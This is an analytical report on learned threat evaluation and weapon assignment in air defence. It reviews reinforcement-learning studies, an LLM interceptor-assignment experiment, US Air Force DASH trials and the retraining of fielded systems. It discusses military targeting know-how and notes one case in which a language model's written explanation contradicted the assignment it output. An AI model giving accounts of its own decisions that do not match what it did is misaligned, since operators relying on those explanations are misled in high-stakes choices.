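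| Most monsters at once | Equal-weights rule | Learned evaluators (*Eval-PPO*, mean of five) | Distance rule | Learned evaluator (*Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 65% | 21% | 41% |
| 5 | 30% | 36% | 9% | 17% |
| 6 | 15% | 16% | 5% | 6% |

*Eval-PPO* reports an improvement of 17.84% in its abstract, but this is a relative figure. The average win rate rose by about six percentage points, from about 33% to 39%. With six monsters, two of the five learned evaluators won less often than the rule. Over 100 independent games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and one near 15% has a standard error of more than three, so the one-point differences in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

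The learned evaluator in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment* had a 41% win rate against four monsters, double that of the distance rule but below the 55% of the equal-weights rule in the other paper. The two experiments trained separate towers, which may fire differently, so these figures don't show which evaluator is better. Both rules are also weak baselines, because nobody tuned their weights to win the game, whereas training adjusted every parameter of the networks to do so.

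When Sun and colleagues varied one feature at a time, their network's threat score mostly moved in the same direction as the formula's. For instance, faster and healthier monsters scored higher. The network's advantage over the formula therefore probably comes from how it weights and combines the features. A rule with well-chosen weights might recover part of that advantage.

### Asking a language model

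A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Further training makes it better at following instructions. Developers can use it for weapon assignment without fitting any new parameters, by describing the situation in text and numbers and asking for an answer.

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assign interceptors to targets. Each request listed the distance and closing speed for each interceptor-target pair, the time until each target would reach its asset, the threat levels, the asset priorities and the previous assignment. They instructed the model in plain language to prefer short distances and high closing speeds, protect important assets and avoid changes unless they were clearly advantageous.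 The model had to reply with a row of numbers, one target for each interceptor. The threat levels were already in the request, so the model assigned weapons but did not evaluate threats.

Before using the reply, ordinary software removed stray characters, checked the format and changed any out-of-range target number to one within the permitted range. If the reply was malformed, the software requested another. After repeated errors or a timeout, it used a conventional optimiser instead. A reply took one to two seconds, and a standard guidance law steered the interceptors in the meantime.

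One of these checks, which moves out-of-range target numbers back into range, could do harm. If the model outputs target 12 when only ten exist, the check changes it to target 10, a valid assignment that the model did not produce. Rejecting the reply would be safer.

The test consisted of one two-dimensional scenario with three assets, ten targets and ten interceptors already in the air. The targets did not manoeuvre. The interceptors stopped all ten targets before any reached an asset. Autenrieb and Ostermann call the performance of conventional optimisers "similar or comparable" but give no figures.

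The language model's contribution is hard to judge because the procedure can take its first assignment from a conventional optimiser, the instructions favour keeping the previous assignment, and the assignments stayed stable during the run. If the run started from the optimiser's answer, software that copied its input might have done as well. Explanations in fluent English also need checking. In a sample reply in the paper, the ten numbers are identical to the previous assignment, but the sentence below them describes two interceptors as reassigned.

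A language model can also draft a course of action from orders, unit reports and map data. Software can easily confirm that a row of ten numbers refers to existing targets, but a written plan is harder to check because the software must first extract the units, times and places, and then compare them with fuel, range and the rules of engagement. A plan can pass all those checks and still be based on a misreading of the enemy.

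### How far a game is from air defence

In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) rated games and military tasks from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics that make a problem hard, so that the two can be compared. Chess scores 0 on seven of them. Its rules never change, the whole board is visible, the goal is clear, and a computer can play an unlimited number of practice games.

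They also rated the management of sensors aboard an airborne radar aircraft, which involves detecting, tracking and identifying other aircraft. None of its ratings is 0, and it scores 3 for tempo, for how fast the situation changes, for clutter and noise, and for risk. The ratings for this task came from a single experienced officer, so a difference of one point means little, but the contrast with chess is large.

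The tower-defence game is much closer to chess. The program receives the exact position, speed and health of each monster it tracks, and losing has no real consequences. Most importantly, every monster is hostile, and the game has no airliners or friendly aircraft. The evaluators therefore learned to rank enemies by the harm they could do, but not to judge intent, which is the harder part of threat evaluation.

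A military simulator can include airliners, radar errors and jamming, but it models them the way its programmers expect them to behave. Walsh and colleagues note that an adversary's electronic countermeasures are difficult to simulate. They also distinguish the quantity of data from how well it represents reality. A million raids simulated from three attack patterns cover only those three patterns.

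### What replaces the written rule

A commander who wants to protect the radar before the fuel depot can enter that order directly in a priority list like Patriot's. In a learned system, the same preference has to come in through something else:

| System | What carries the priorities | How to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Points, thresholds, asset priorities | Edit the entry |
| Supervised learning | Labels, the mix of examples, the penalty for each kind of error | Relabel or reweight the examples and retrain |
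| Reinforcement learning | The reward and the simulator | Change them and retrain |
| Language model | The prompt and the model's earlier training | Reword the prompt or change the model |

In the tower-defence game, surviving a step earns 0.1 points, so surviving all 200 steps earns 20, four times the 5-point bonus for winning. Five kills make up for one attack on the base. A shell that hits earns points equal to its damage, and a shell that misses loses the same number, which discourages wasteful shots but also desperate ones. A commander might dispute the preferences built into any of these values.

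A reward for real air defence would have to score a destroyed airliner and a damaged runway on the same scale. If it left out airliners, training would not discourage the policy from shooting them down. Even a sensible reward does not show what the policy will do. Doubling the penalty for an attack on the base might make the tower fire earlier, conserve shells or behave as before, and developers have to retrain and test the policy to find out.

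Prompts are easier to read and quicker to change. Autenrieb and Ostermann consider it an advantage that their method has no predefined weights, because weights need adjusting for each scenario. But the model still has to weigh a short distance against an important asset. An optimiser's weights make that trade-off explicit, whereas a prompt with the words "prefer" and "prioritize" leaves it to parameters that OpenAI fitted for general use.

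People can keep part of the decision in a written rule. Suppose a commander considers shooting down an airliner 20 times as bad as letting one attacker through, and assume every shot hits. Firing then reduces the expected harm only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 20/21, or about 95%. The commander can read and change that threshold, even though a learned model supplies the probability. If only 60% of the aircraft that the model rates 95% likely to be hostile actually are, the threshold gives much less protection than it seems to.

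### Which method suits which task

The Naval Postgraduate School team compared eight methods for 28 functions, from first detection to the assessment of damage after an attack. Burns and colleagues scored each method on four questions: what kind of output the function needs, what kind of learning the data allow, whether the system must explain itself, and how many inputs it uses. A method received 1, 0 or −1 on each. Some of the results were:

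| Function | Best-scoring method | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object, keeping its track | Clustering | Groups similar data without labels |
| Identifying a track, choosing a weapon | Logistic regression or association | Estimates the probability of a category, or finds if-then patterns |
| Judging urgency and priority | Linear regression | Fits a weighted sum to a number |
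| Checking the rules of engagement | Association | Finds if-then patterns |

Neural networks scored poorly because the team required explanations for nearly every function. For setting a target's priority, linear regression scored 4 and a neural network scored 2, entirely because of this requirement. With 100 or more inputs, both would score 2.

The scores reflect general properties of the methods, which the team did not run on air defence data. For identification and priority, the team assumed that labelled data sets already existed, but getting such data for hostile aircraft is the main difficulty. The choice of association for the rules of engagement is also doubtful, because association finds what usually went together in past cases, whereas rules of engagement state what is allowed. Software can apply a written rule without learning it from examples.

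RAND's ratings explain the appeal of conventional methods for assignment. Walsh and colleagues scored deep Q-learning, an optimiser for planning air attacks, and a greedy rule that schedules missions in order of priority until resources run out. The scale again runs from 0 to 4, but here high scores are good:

| Capability | Deep Q-learning | Optimiser | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best or nearly the best answer | 3 | 4 | 1 |
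| Never gives an invalid answer | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Copes with unexpected situations | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Improves with training or experience | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Experts can understand its answers | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Experts can verify that it works as intended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The study also asked 49 experts in artificial intelligence, most of whom worked in military settings, which capabilities matter for which problems. For fast-changing situations, 19 wrote that learning helps a system adapt. For high-stakes decisions, several warned that systems that learn by trial and error may make unacceptable mistakes. Air defence changes quickly and has high stakes, so it needs a system that can learn and that experts can verify. Of the six systems that Walsh and colleagues compare in detail, the two that learn score 0 for verification, while the four that do not learn score 3 or 4.

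One way around this is to divide the work between a learned model and conventional software. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves, also scores 0 for verification, but it gets full marks for never proposing an illegal move. In air defence, developers could similarly use a learned model only for estimates for which people struggle to choose weights, such as an aircraft's type or a kill probability. Experts could then verify the optimiser and the written rules with established methods, but they would still have to check whether the estimates were right.

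## Does a fielded system go on learning?

A model that estimates aircraft types or kill probabilities well today may estimate them badly in six months, once the enemy has new aircraft or tactics. Manufacturers and military offices often describe their software as "adaptive" or "continuously updated". They may mean that it refreshes its picture of the situation, that developers keep replacing the model with newer versions, or that the system changes its own parameters while in use.

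### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Take a learned threat evaluator at an airfield (all scores are invented):

- An updated picture: an aircraft turns toward the airfield, and its threat score rises from 4 to 8. The inputs have changed, but the parameters have not.
- Retraining: developers collect recordings, fit new parameters away from operations and release a new version. The same aircraft on the same path now scores 6. Until the next release, the model is frozen.
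- Learning in service: the system changes its own parameters during operations, and nobody issues a release. The same approach might score 8 in the morning and 6 in the evening.

Even the Patriot of 1987 updated its picture by re-sorting its list of targets every second under the same rules. If a deterministic system gives a recorded track a different score on replay with the same settings, something in the software has changed, and if nobody has installed a new version, the system has learned in service.

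A system that learned in service could update its kill probabilities. The firing policies described earlier would keep using 0.7 even after three misses in a row. If that figure came from seven hits in ten test shots, a system that added its own shots to the record would have 7 hits in 13 after the three misses, and would lower its estimate to 0.54. An optimiser might then assign two missiles to the next target instead of one. That would make sense if the enemy had started jamming, but would waste missiles if the misses were bad luck.

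### Why a fixed system ages

The F-35 fighter identifies radars by comparing their signals with a built-in library. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, describes a case in which this failed. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, an F-35 patrolling NATO's eastern flank did not identify an SA-20, a Russian-made air defence missile system, although intelligence reports placed one there. The wing's commander suspected that the SA-20 was operating in a mode reserved for wartime. The aircraft flagged the signal, ground staff updated the data, and NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system. A learned model can become outdated in the same way, because its parameters reflect the signals and tactics in its training data.

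How much this matters depends on whether updates arrive before the enemy changes again. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, the head of US Naval Surface Forces said in January 2025 that retrieving and analysing the data from the first engagement in the Red Sea took about 40 days. By then, the Navy needed about 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks. Suppose an enemy modifies its drones every eight weeks, and a fix takes two weeks to write and test after the analysis. Cutting the analysis from 40 days to two would increase the time the fix is useful, before the drones change again, from two days to 40.

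### Software updates in the Red Sea

US warships fired more than 200 missiles in the fighting against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was attacking ships. Navy Times (2024) describes how the Navy studied these engagements. Crews sent in accounts of the fighting and recordings from their radars and combat systems. Specialists from the Navy, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, reviewed the material. They sent urgent advice straight back to the ships, such as better ways to configure their systems, and looked for fixes to the Aegis software. A carrier strike group tested software changes before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East.

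Aviation Week reports that fixes took two weeks to three months to reach the fleet. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that naval forces used this feedback loop for tactical and software updates 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days. In April 2026, the admiral in charge of the Navy's integrated warfare systems said that the fighting from the Red Sea to the war with Iran had shortened the cycle. *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reports that he credited automated testing with helping his office judge quickly whether an update was ready.

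The Navy updated its systems quickly, but these accounts do not show that it retrained a learned model. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose centre led the analysis, would not describe the software changes. He did outline one adjustment, which was to concentrate on the speeds of weapons seen in the Red Sea instead of those that China or Russia might fire. Engineers could make that change by editing a threshold.

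### Ukraine's data for developers

Ukraine has said more about training data. Its government set up Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform built on software from the US company Palantir, where developers train and test models on video and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed-type attack drones. The Ministry of Defence says that service members collect the video and images. By June 2026, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

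In March 2026, Ukraine also began to open its battlefield data to allies (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). According to DW, the collection holds more than two million hours of drone footage and grows by over five terabytes a day. Officials restrict access to the data. Developers submit their training code to a secure platform instead of handling the footage themselves, according to UNITED24 Media. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine "must outperform Russia in every technological cycle" (quoted in Steckler and Winter-Levy, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, 2026).

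New footage lets developers retrain their models as Russian drones change. The ministry claims that real data significantly improve target recognition, but it gives no before-and-after figures and does not say how often frontline units receive new versions. The models it describes in most detail recognise and pursue drones but do not rank threats or divide a limited stock of weapons among them.

### Retraining in hours or minutes

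Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes a process of retraining, although it opens by saying that Aegis "learns from every mission". Mission data go to a company centre ashore, where specialists process them and update "weights" files. In a neural network, weights are the parameters. One purpose is to help the radar distinguish real threats from other tracks. Lockheed Martin says the process takes hours, compared with weeks when people did it manually. There is no independent confirmation of these figures.

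The company is also working with the Navy to move the processing onto ships so that updates become almost immediate. The system would be learning in service only if new weights took effect without a separate release. If someone aboard had to test and install each file, the retraining would only have moved to the ship.

Lockheed Martin (2026) also reports testing a learned identification model on an F-35 in Nevada. Engineers used an automated tool to label a new class of radio or radar signal, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The pilot saw results from both the existing system and the new one. Trevithick notes that nobody outside the project knows how long the whole process took, including getting the data to the engineers and the new model back to the aircraft. Lockheed Martin used its own money for the project, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The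 test does not mean that the model is in service.

The company makes a similar claim for underwater sounds. In ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates SensorMAX at RIMPAC 2026* (2026), it says operators of its sonar analysis system can record a new sound, label it, retrain the model and send out the update in under five minutes. That may be long enough to teach a model one new signal, but it leaves people little time to find out what else the retraining changed.

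### No confirmed case of learning in service

No fielded threat-evaluation or weapon-assignment system has been publicly confirmed to learn in service. Armed forces keep many details secret, so one may exist, but the public evidence suggests that the ability is still a goal. *RTML*, an undated programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes current learned systems as generally unable to adapt to new data in the field. Trevithick calls an aircraft system that could analyse an unknown signal and update itself in flight a "holy grail".

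The Pentagon expects some systems to change in use. Its operational testing manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning, but it requires testers to describe unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its inputs.

Official descriptions can make learning in service seem more common than the evidence supports. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes machine-learning systems in general as "continuously evolving", although a frozen model stays the same until someone replaces it. According to a DARPA notice reproduced by Govly, DISCORD, a planned tool for generating tactics, should "continuously adapt" to changes in its environment. A frozen model that generates different tactics in each new situation could fit that description.

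### What the Pentagon asked for in September 2026

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicits software that combines radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. The unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, set a proposal deadline of September 24, 2026. The software should make new data available to users within five seconds, preferably two. It would send results to operators and directly to automated command-and-control software. Military Times links the growing interest in such tools to a shortage of expensive interceptors, which forces operators to decide quickly where to use them.

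Four passages bear on what the software would update:

| Wording | Role in the solicitation | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| "continuously updated understanding of space and missile threats" | Overall aim | The picture |
| "continuously update weapons-system performance models in real time" | Description of the desired product | The picture or the parameters |
| "capture of decision-support analytics into workflows and training models" | Required | Possibly the data for later training |
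| "automated deployment, monitoring, retraining, and sustainment in operational environments" | Advantage in a proposal | The parameters |

The line about "weapons-system performance models" is the hardest to interpret because it could mean updating either stored facts or a learned model. If the software lists an enemy missile's maximum range as 300 km and sensors then track one flying 350 km, correcting the entry changes a fact about the enemy but not the rule that uses it. But if the performance model is a neural network that predicts the missile's flight, updating it in real time would mean changing its parameters during operations.

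The line about "training models" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software should save its assessments to train later versions, in which case its mistakes could end up in the training data. It could also refer to models used to train people.

The Defense Innovation Unit clearly wants an updated picture, and it would favour a bidder who can also automate retraining. It doesn't explicitly ask for a system that learns in service, but automated retraining would differ little from that in practice if software retrained a model and deployed the result without anyone's approval.

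### What can go wrong when parameters change

Training on new cases can destroy what a model learned from old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model adds 4 points if a track is fast and 6 if it is low, so a fast, low cruise missile scores 10. Developers then retrain it only on data from months when a unit saw nothing but slow, low, harmless objects, such as birds and friendly drones. Retraining cuts the points for "low" to 0 but leaves the points for "fast" at 4, because the new data contain no fast tracks. The cruise missile now scores 4.

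Giving 10 points for "fast" and 0 for "low" would have fit both the old and the new cases, but nothing in the new data moved the parameters toward those values. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old cases into each retraining. A system that learns in service would have to store those cases or protect its earlier skills in some other way.

Drift is gradual change over many updates. Suppose testers accept any version whose detection rate is at most half a percentage point below that of the previous version. Twenty updates could all pass and still lower detection from 95% to 85%. Testers would notice the drop if they also compared each version with the original. A system that learns in service may have no separate versions to compare unless it saves copies of its parameters.

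An enemy who suspects that its behaviour is being recorded for retraining can also corrupt the data by acting in ways that mislead the system. The recordings may look genuine because the sensors worked correctly. Restricting access to the data, as Ukraine does, helps against theft and tampering but not against staged behaviour. Analysts can look for suspicious cases and remove them before retraining, whereas a system that learns in service may use them at once.

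Frequent updates can leave units with different versions of the software. The Navy sent its Red Sea fixes to deployed ships first and added them to the wider fleet's software later. DOT&E issued a report on one Aegis variant in March 2025, while the Navy still had to update its test plan for two others. Suppose two ships share the defence of a convoy, and one ship's software gives a track a 90% probability of being hostile while the other's gives it 40%. The first ship's crew may leave the track to the second ship because that ship is closer, while the second ship's software ranks the track too low to engage.

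A common version for all ships would avoid this, but it could delay urgent fixes. Taylor (2026), in *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*, reports that the company has delivered software intended to move the Navy toward a single Aegis baseline with updates every six months. Some variety may also be useful. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, a Navy official expects to need a "fleet of models" for target recognition in different environments, and says that keeping track of which to use where is an ongoing challenge. If ships learned in service, each could have its own version within hours.

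### Learning from its own decisions

A system's decisions can also distort the data used to train its next version. Suppose crews follow a system's advice and engage 50 ambiguous tracks, all with similar speeds and heights and no identification reply. They log all 50 as hostile because they fired at them, but only 40 actually were. Retraining on this log teaches the model that such tracks are always hostile, when the true figure is 80%.

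That error can change later decisions. The earlier commander's 95% threshold counts a downed airliner as 20 missed attackers, so the crew should hold fire when the probability that a track is hostile is 80%. After retraining, the model puts that probability close to 100%, and the threshold no longer protects the harmless aircraft. Suppose the next 50 such tracks include ten airliners, and every shot hits. Firing at all of them does 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm, while holding fire does 40. If the crews fire and log the results as before, the record will show 100 hostile tracks out of 100, although only 80 were hostile, and the error will appear to have twice as much evidence behind it.

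Collecting more data in the same way will not correct the error. The labels have to come from something other than the decision to fire, such as wreckage, intelligence or flight plans, and cases without such evidence should stay "unknown". Even then, the confirmed cases may be unrepresentative. If airlines report all ten airliners missing but investigators can confirm only 20 of the 40 attackers, attackers make up 67% of the confirmed cases (20 of 30) instead of the true 80% (40 of 50), and the model will underestimate the threat.

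Confirmation can also take days or weeks, which is a particular problem for learning in service. It may be clear within seconds whether a missile hit its target, but seldom whether the target was hostile. Kill probabilities are therefore better suited to learning in service than judgements of intent.

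## Do learned systems decide better than rules or people?

Learned systems need data, simulators, retraining and repeated checks, which are worthwhile only if the systems decide better than the crews and rule-based software already in place. The best-known evidence comes from experiments the US Air Force has run since April 2025, comparing new battle-management tools with its own staff. The tools were much faster than people, and the Air Force rated them at least as accurate. But it did not compare them with a rule-based system, and it has not said which tools were trained on data. Researchers have compared learned systems with rules in simulations, where the result depends heavily on how good the rules are.

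### The three experiments of 2025

The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasts two weeks, and each of the three in 2025 dealt with a single step of command and control. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post, first work through a simulated scenario with their home-station tools. Software teams then write programs to help the managers and test those programs in further runs.

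For DASH-1, held in April 2025, four companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for US and Canadian battle managers. The tools had to recommend what to do about each object in the scenario, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes the results from the project's leader, Colonel Christopher Cannon. With the tools, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

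Practice may explain part of the improvement. The crews worked first without the tools and then with them in a "similar but not identical" scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. If half the crews had started with the tools, the Air Force could have separated the effect of the software from that of practice.

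DASH-2, held in July 2025, covered weapon assignment. Six companies and a military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon against an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, projected that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%.

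Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten courses of action and the crew produced three, but the software's "weren't necessarily completely viable", partly because some did not account for the weather.

The published speeds for DASH-2 do not agree. Ohlund's figure and one operator's estimate come from DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025):

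| Source | Time for people | Time for software | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in The War Zone | 16 minutes | About 8 seconds | 120 (calculated) |
| Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | Not given | Not given | 16 |
| Official release, Department of War | Not given | Under 10 seconds | Not given |
| A battle manager, in DefenseScoop | About 10 minutes | Not given | Not given |

Claude introduced his figures with "I think it was roughly". The number 16 appears once as minutes and once as a ratio, so someone may have confused the two, but the sources do not settle this. The counts of options also conflict. According to the official release, the machines generated 30 times more options than people, and two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Claude's count of ten options against three gives a ratio of about 3. He may have been counting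 complete plans, while the release counted every workable pairing of weapon and target.

For DASH-3, in September 2025, six companies and a military team built tools that draft courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from US, Canadian and British staff, who typically took around 19 minutes. Ohlund said that the software needed less than a minute and was "up to 90% faster". A minute is about 95% less than 19 minutes, so the 90% figure cannot come from comparing these two times.

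### What lies behind 97% and 48%

Ohlund gave most of the caveats about DASH-3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers wanted to take people "outside of their comfort zone". Most of the staff had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% therefore measures how people performed under stress on unfamiliar problems, and a staff trained for such problems would probably have done better.

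The data were also unfamiliar. The Air Force used unclassified approximations because real networks and weapons data are classified, and clearing new software to use them can take months. People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing material, including tables of each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. The experiment therefore tested how well each side used the numbers it was given, although such numbers may be wrong in a real operation.

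The company behind the 97% figure had first "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The software then generated the options in under a minute, but that time excludes the preparation, which was much of the work. In a war, new intelligence reports and orders would keep arriving, and someone would have to prepare them too or accept less reliable results.

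The Air Force also compared its best tool with typical human performance. If seven tools all had a true success rate of 80%, and judges rated 30 options from each (invented numbers), the best of the seven would score nearly 90% on average by luck. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of the gap between 97% and 48%. A bigger problem is that the release gives no figures for the other six tools, so a commander cannot tell how well an average one did, and it also omits the best human team's result.

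Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. One company's software recommended actions, a second's matched weapons to them, and a third's built complete courses of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six in the same time with the tools. This is one team's experience, and the team also had an extra week of practice.

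Tools that work well separately may not work well in a chain. Suppose three tools are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one. The chain is then right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). MASH was a chance to measure this, but the Air Force has not published accuracy figures. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still going on and that "initial trends" showed faster decisions.

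Another DASH followed in July 2026. Teams built tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during a run. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded how the crews performed with and without the new tools. The account gives neither speeds nor error rates, and the 2025 results are still the most detailed in the series on accuracy.

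### Were the tools learned systems?

The Air Force has not said whether the software it tested was learned or rule-based. According to its account of DASH-1, developers were free to choose how their software made decisions. One industry participant spoke of "agentic AI", meaning software that acts on its own initiative, and Breaking Defense used similar language. In the DASH-3 release, Ohlund mentioned large language models, but only as a general risk. The MASH release refers to "artificial intelligence and automation software services", which could include conventional programs. The Air Force asked DefenseScoop not to name the companies in DASH-2, so outsiders cannot look up their methods.

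An optimiser or a set of if-then rules could have done much of what the Air Force reported. Given a table of kill probabilities and a list of available weapons, a conventional program can rank thousands of weapon-target pairings within seconds. Ohlund explained the results of DASH-3 by saying "The computer does not forget", which is also true of an ordinary database.

A comparison with people can't show whether a learned tool is better than older software. Suppose that a crew finds valid answers 48% of the time, a learned tool 97% and a well-made optimiser 98% (the last figure is invented). An experiment that compared only the crew and the learned tool would show a large gain, even though the optimiser was slightly better. To find out what learning contributes, researchers have to run the learned tool and the optimiser on the same problems.

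The squadron's commander told DefenseScoop that the organisers' aim was to show that the process was better, "not that vendor A is better than vendor B".

### A learned policy against a drone swarm

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) compares a learned system with a rule in simulation. Four fixed weapons defend an area containing three protected zones against 50 attack drones. Each weapon has to turn toward a drone before it can fire, and then needs half a second to recharge. The battlefield is 200 metres across, so the fastest drones can reach a zone in about five seconds. The defender sees noisy positions and often misjudges the drones' explosive power, classifying medium-power drones correctly only 40% of the time.

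The learned policy chooses a target for each weapon at every step. Palmas trained it over 80 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, the method described earlier for the tower-defence game. The only reward was a penalty each time a drone hit a zone, equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. Palmas also blocked the policy from choosing drones that were already gone, which made training about ten times faster.

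He then ran the policy and a hand-written rule through 500 simulated attacks:

| Measure | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage, as a share of the possible damage | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time weapons spent locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Use of available weapons | 55.0% | 63.3% |

The learned policy thus reduced damage by 11 percentage points, or 22% relative to the rule. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because its standard error over 500 independent attacks would be at most about three points. Palmas works for a company, Artificial Twin, but he has released the code and the trained policy, so others can check the result.

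The rule is a much weaker opponent than it looks. It gives drone i the score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{e_i}\sum_j \frac{d_{ij}}{v_j r_j}$$

Here e_i is the drone's explosive power, from 1 to 3, and d_ij is its distance from the centre of zone j. The zone's value is v_j and its radius is r_j. A low score means high priority, and the rule adds 1,000 to the score of any drone that is already gone. Dividing by the zone's value was presumably meant to favour drones near valuable zones. But the formula adds up the distances to all three zones, and this has the opposite effect:

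| Zone | Value | Radius | Weight of the distance, 1/(v × r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 m | 0.050 |
| B | 5 | 30 m | 0.0067 |
| C | 10 | 20 m | 0.005 |

The rule weights the distance to zone A, the least valuable, ten times as heavily as the distance to zone C, the most valuable. A low-power drone about to hit the centre of A scores 0.92, and a high-power drone about to hit the centre of C scores 0.98. The rule targets the lower score first, so it picks the drone that would do 2 units of damage over the one that would do 30. If the released code follows the printed formula, the learned policy beat a rule that often protected the wrong zone. Anyone who noticed this could fix the rule in minutes, for instance by dividing each drone's potential damage by its time to arrival.

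The learned policy also had information that the rule does not use. It received the drones' recent positions, from which it could work out their headings, and the direction each weapon pointed. Some of the policy's advantage may therefore come from choosing drones that a weapon can reach without a long turn, which a written rule could also do. This is probably not the whole explanation, since Palmas found only a weak correlation between damage and the time spent locked on.

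Palmas's tests do not establish his claim that the policy adapts to changes in the density and layout of an attack without retraining. The drones' starting positions, types and paths varied between attacks, but always within the ranges used in training. The number of drones, the zones, the weapons and the sensor errors stayed the same. The drones followed preset paths and did not react to the defence. He leaves decoys, stealthy drones and coordinated attacks to future work, and the simulation contains no friendly aircraft.

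### What a fair baseline would be

A weak baseline can make a mediocre system look good. In the earlier example with two weapons and two threats, the threat-by-threat rule left an expected damage of 8.4, and an optimiser reached the best possible value, 5.4. A hypothetical learned policy that finds the best assignment two times in three, and otherwise makes the same choice as the rule, would average 6.4. Its developers could truthfully report 24% less damage than the rule, even though the policy's average is 19% above the optimiser's result.

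Palmas tuned the training settings of his learned policy but describes no similar tuning of the rule, a weakness shared by the tower-defence studies. His paper also mentions a rule that tries to minimise expected loss, based on a drone's distance from impact and the value of the zone, but the results compare the learned policy only with the flawed score and a policy that picks targets at random.

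A conventional optimiser could probably run fast enough for this simulation, which has only four weapons and 50 drones, since Ahuja and colleagues' approximate method solved larger problems in a fraction of a second. The optimiser would need a threat value for each drone, which it could calculate from the drone's estimated power and the zone it seemed to be heading for. It would also need a kill probability for each pairing of weapon and drone, lowered if the weapon had a long way to turn.

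There is still good reason to think that learning might work better. The basic assignment formula covers one round of firing, whereas training by trial and error covers the whole attack. A learned policy can learn to turn a weapon toward where the next drones will arrive, even if this wastes a shot now. An optimiser that plans several steps ahead could do the same, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly, and it has to predict the drones' movements from noisy sensor data. Palmas reports that his policy intercepts some drones pre-emptively, which fits this argument, but he did not compare it with either a single-round or a multi-step optimiser.

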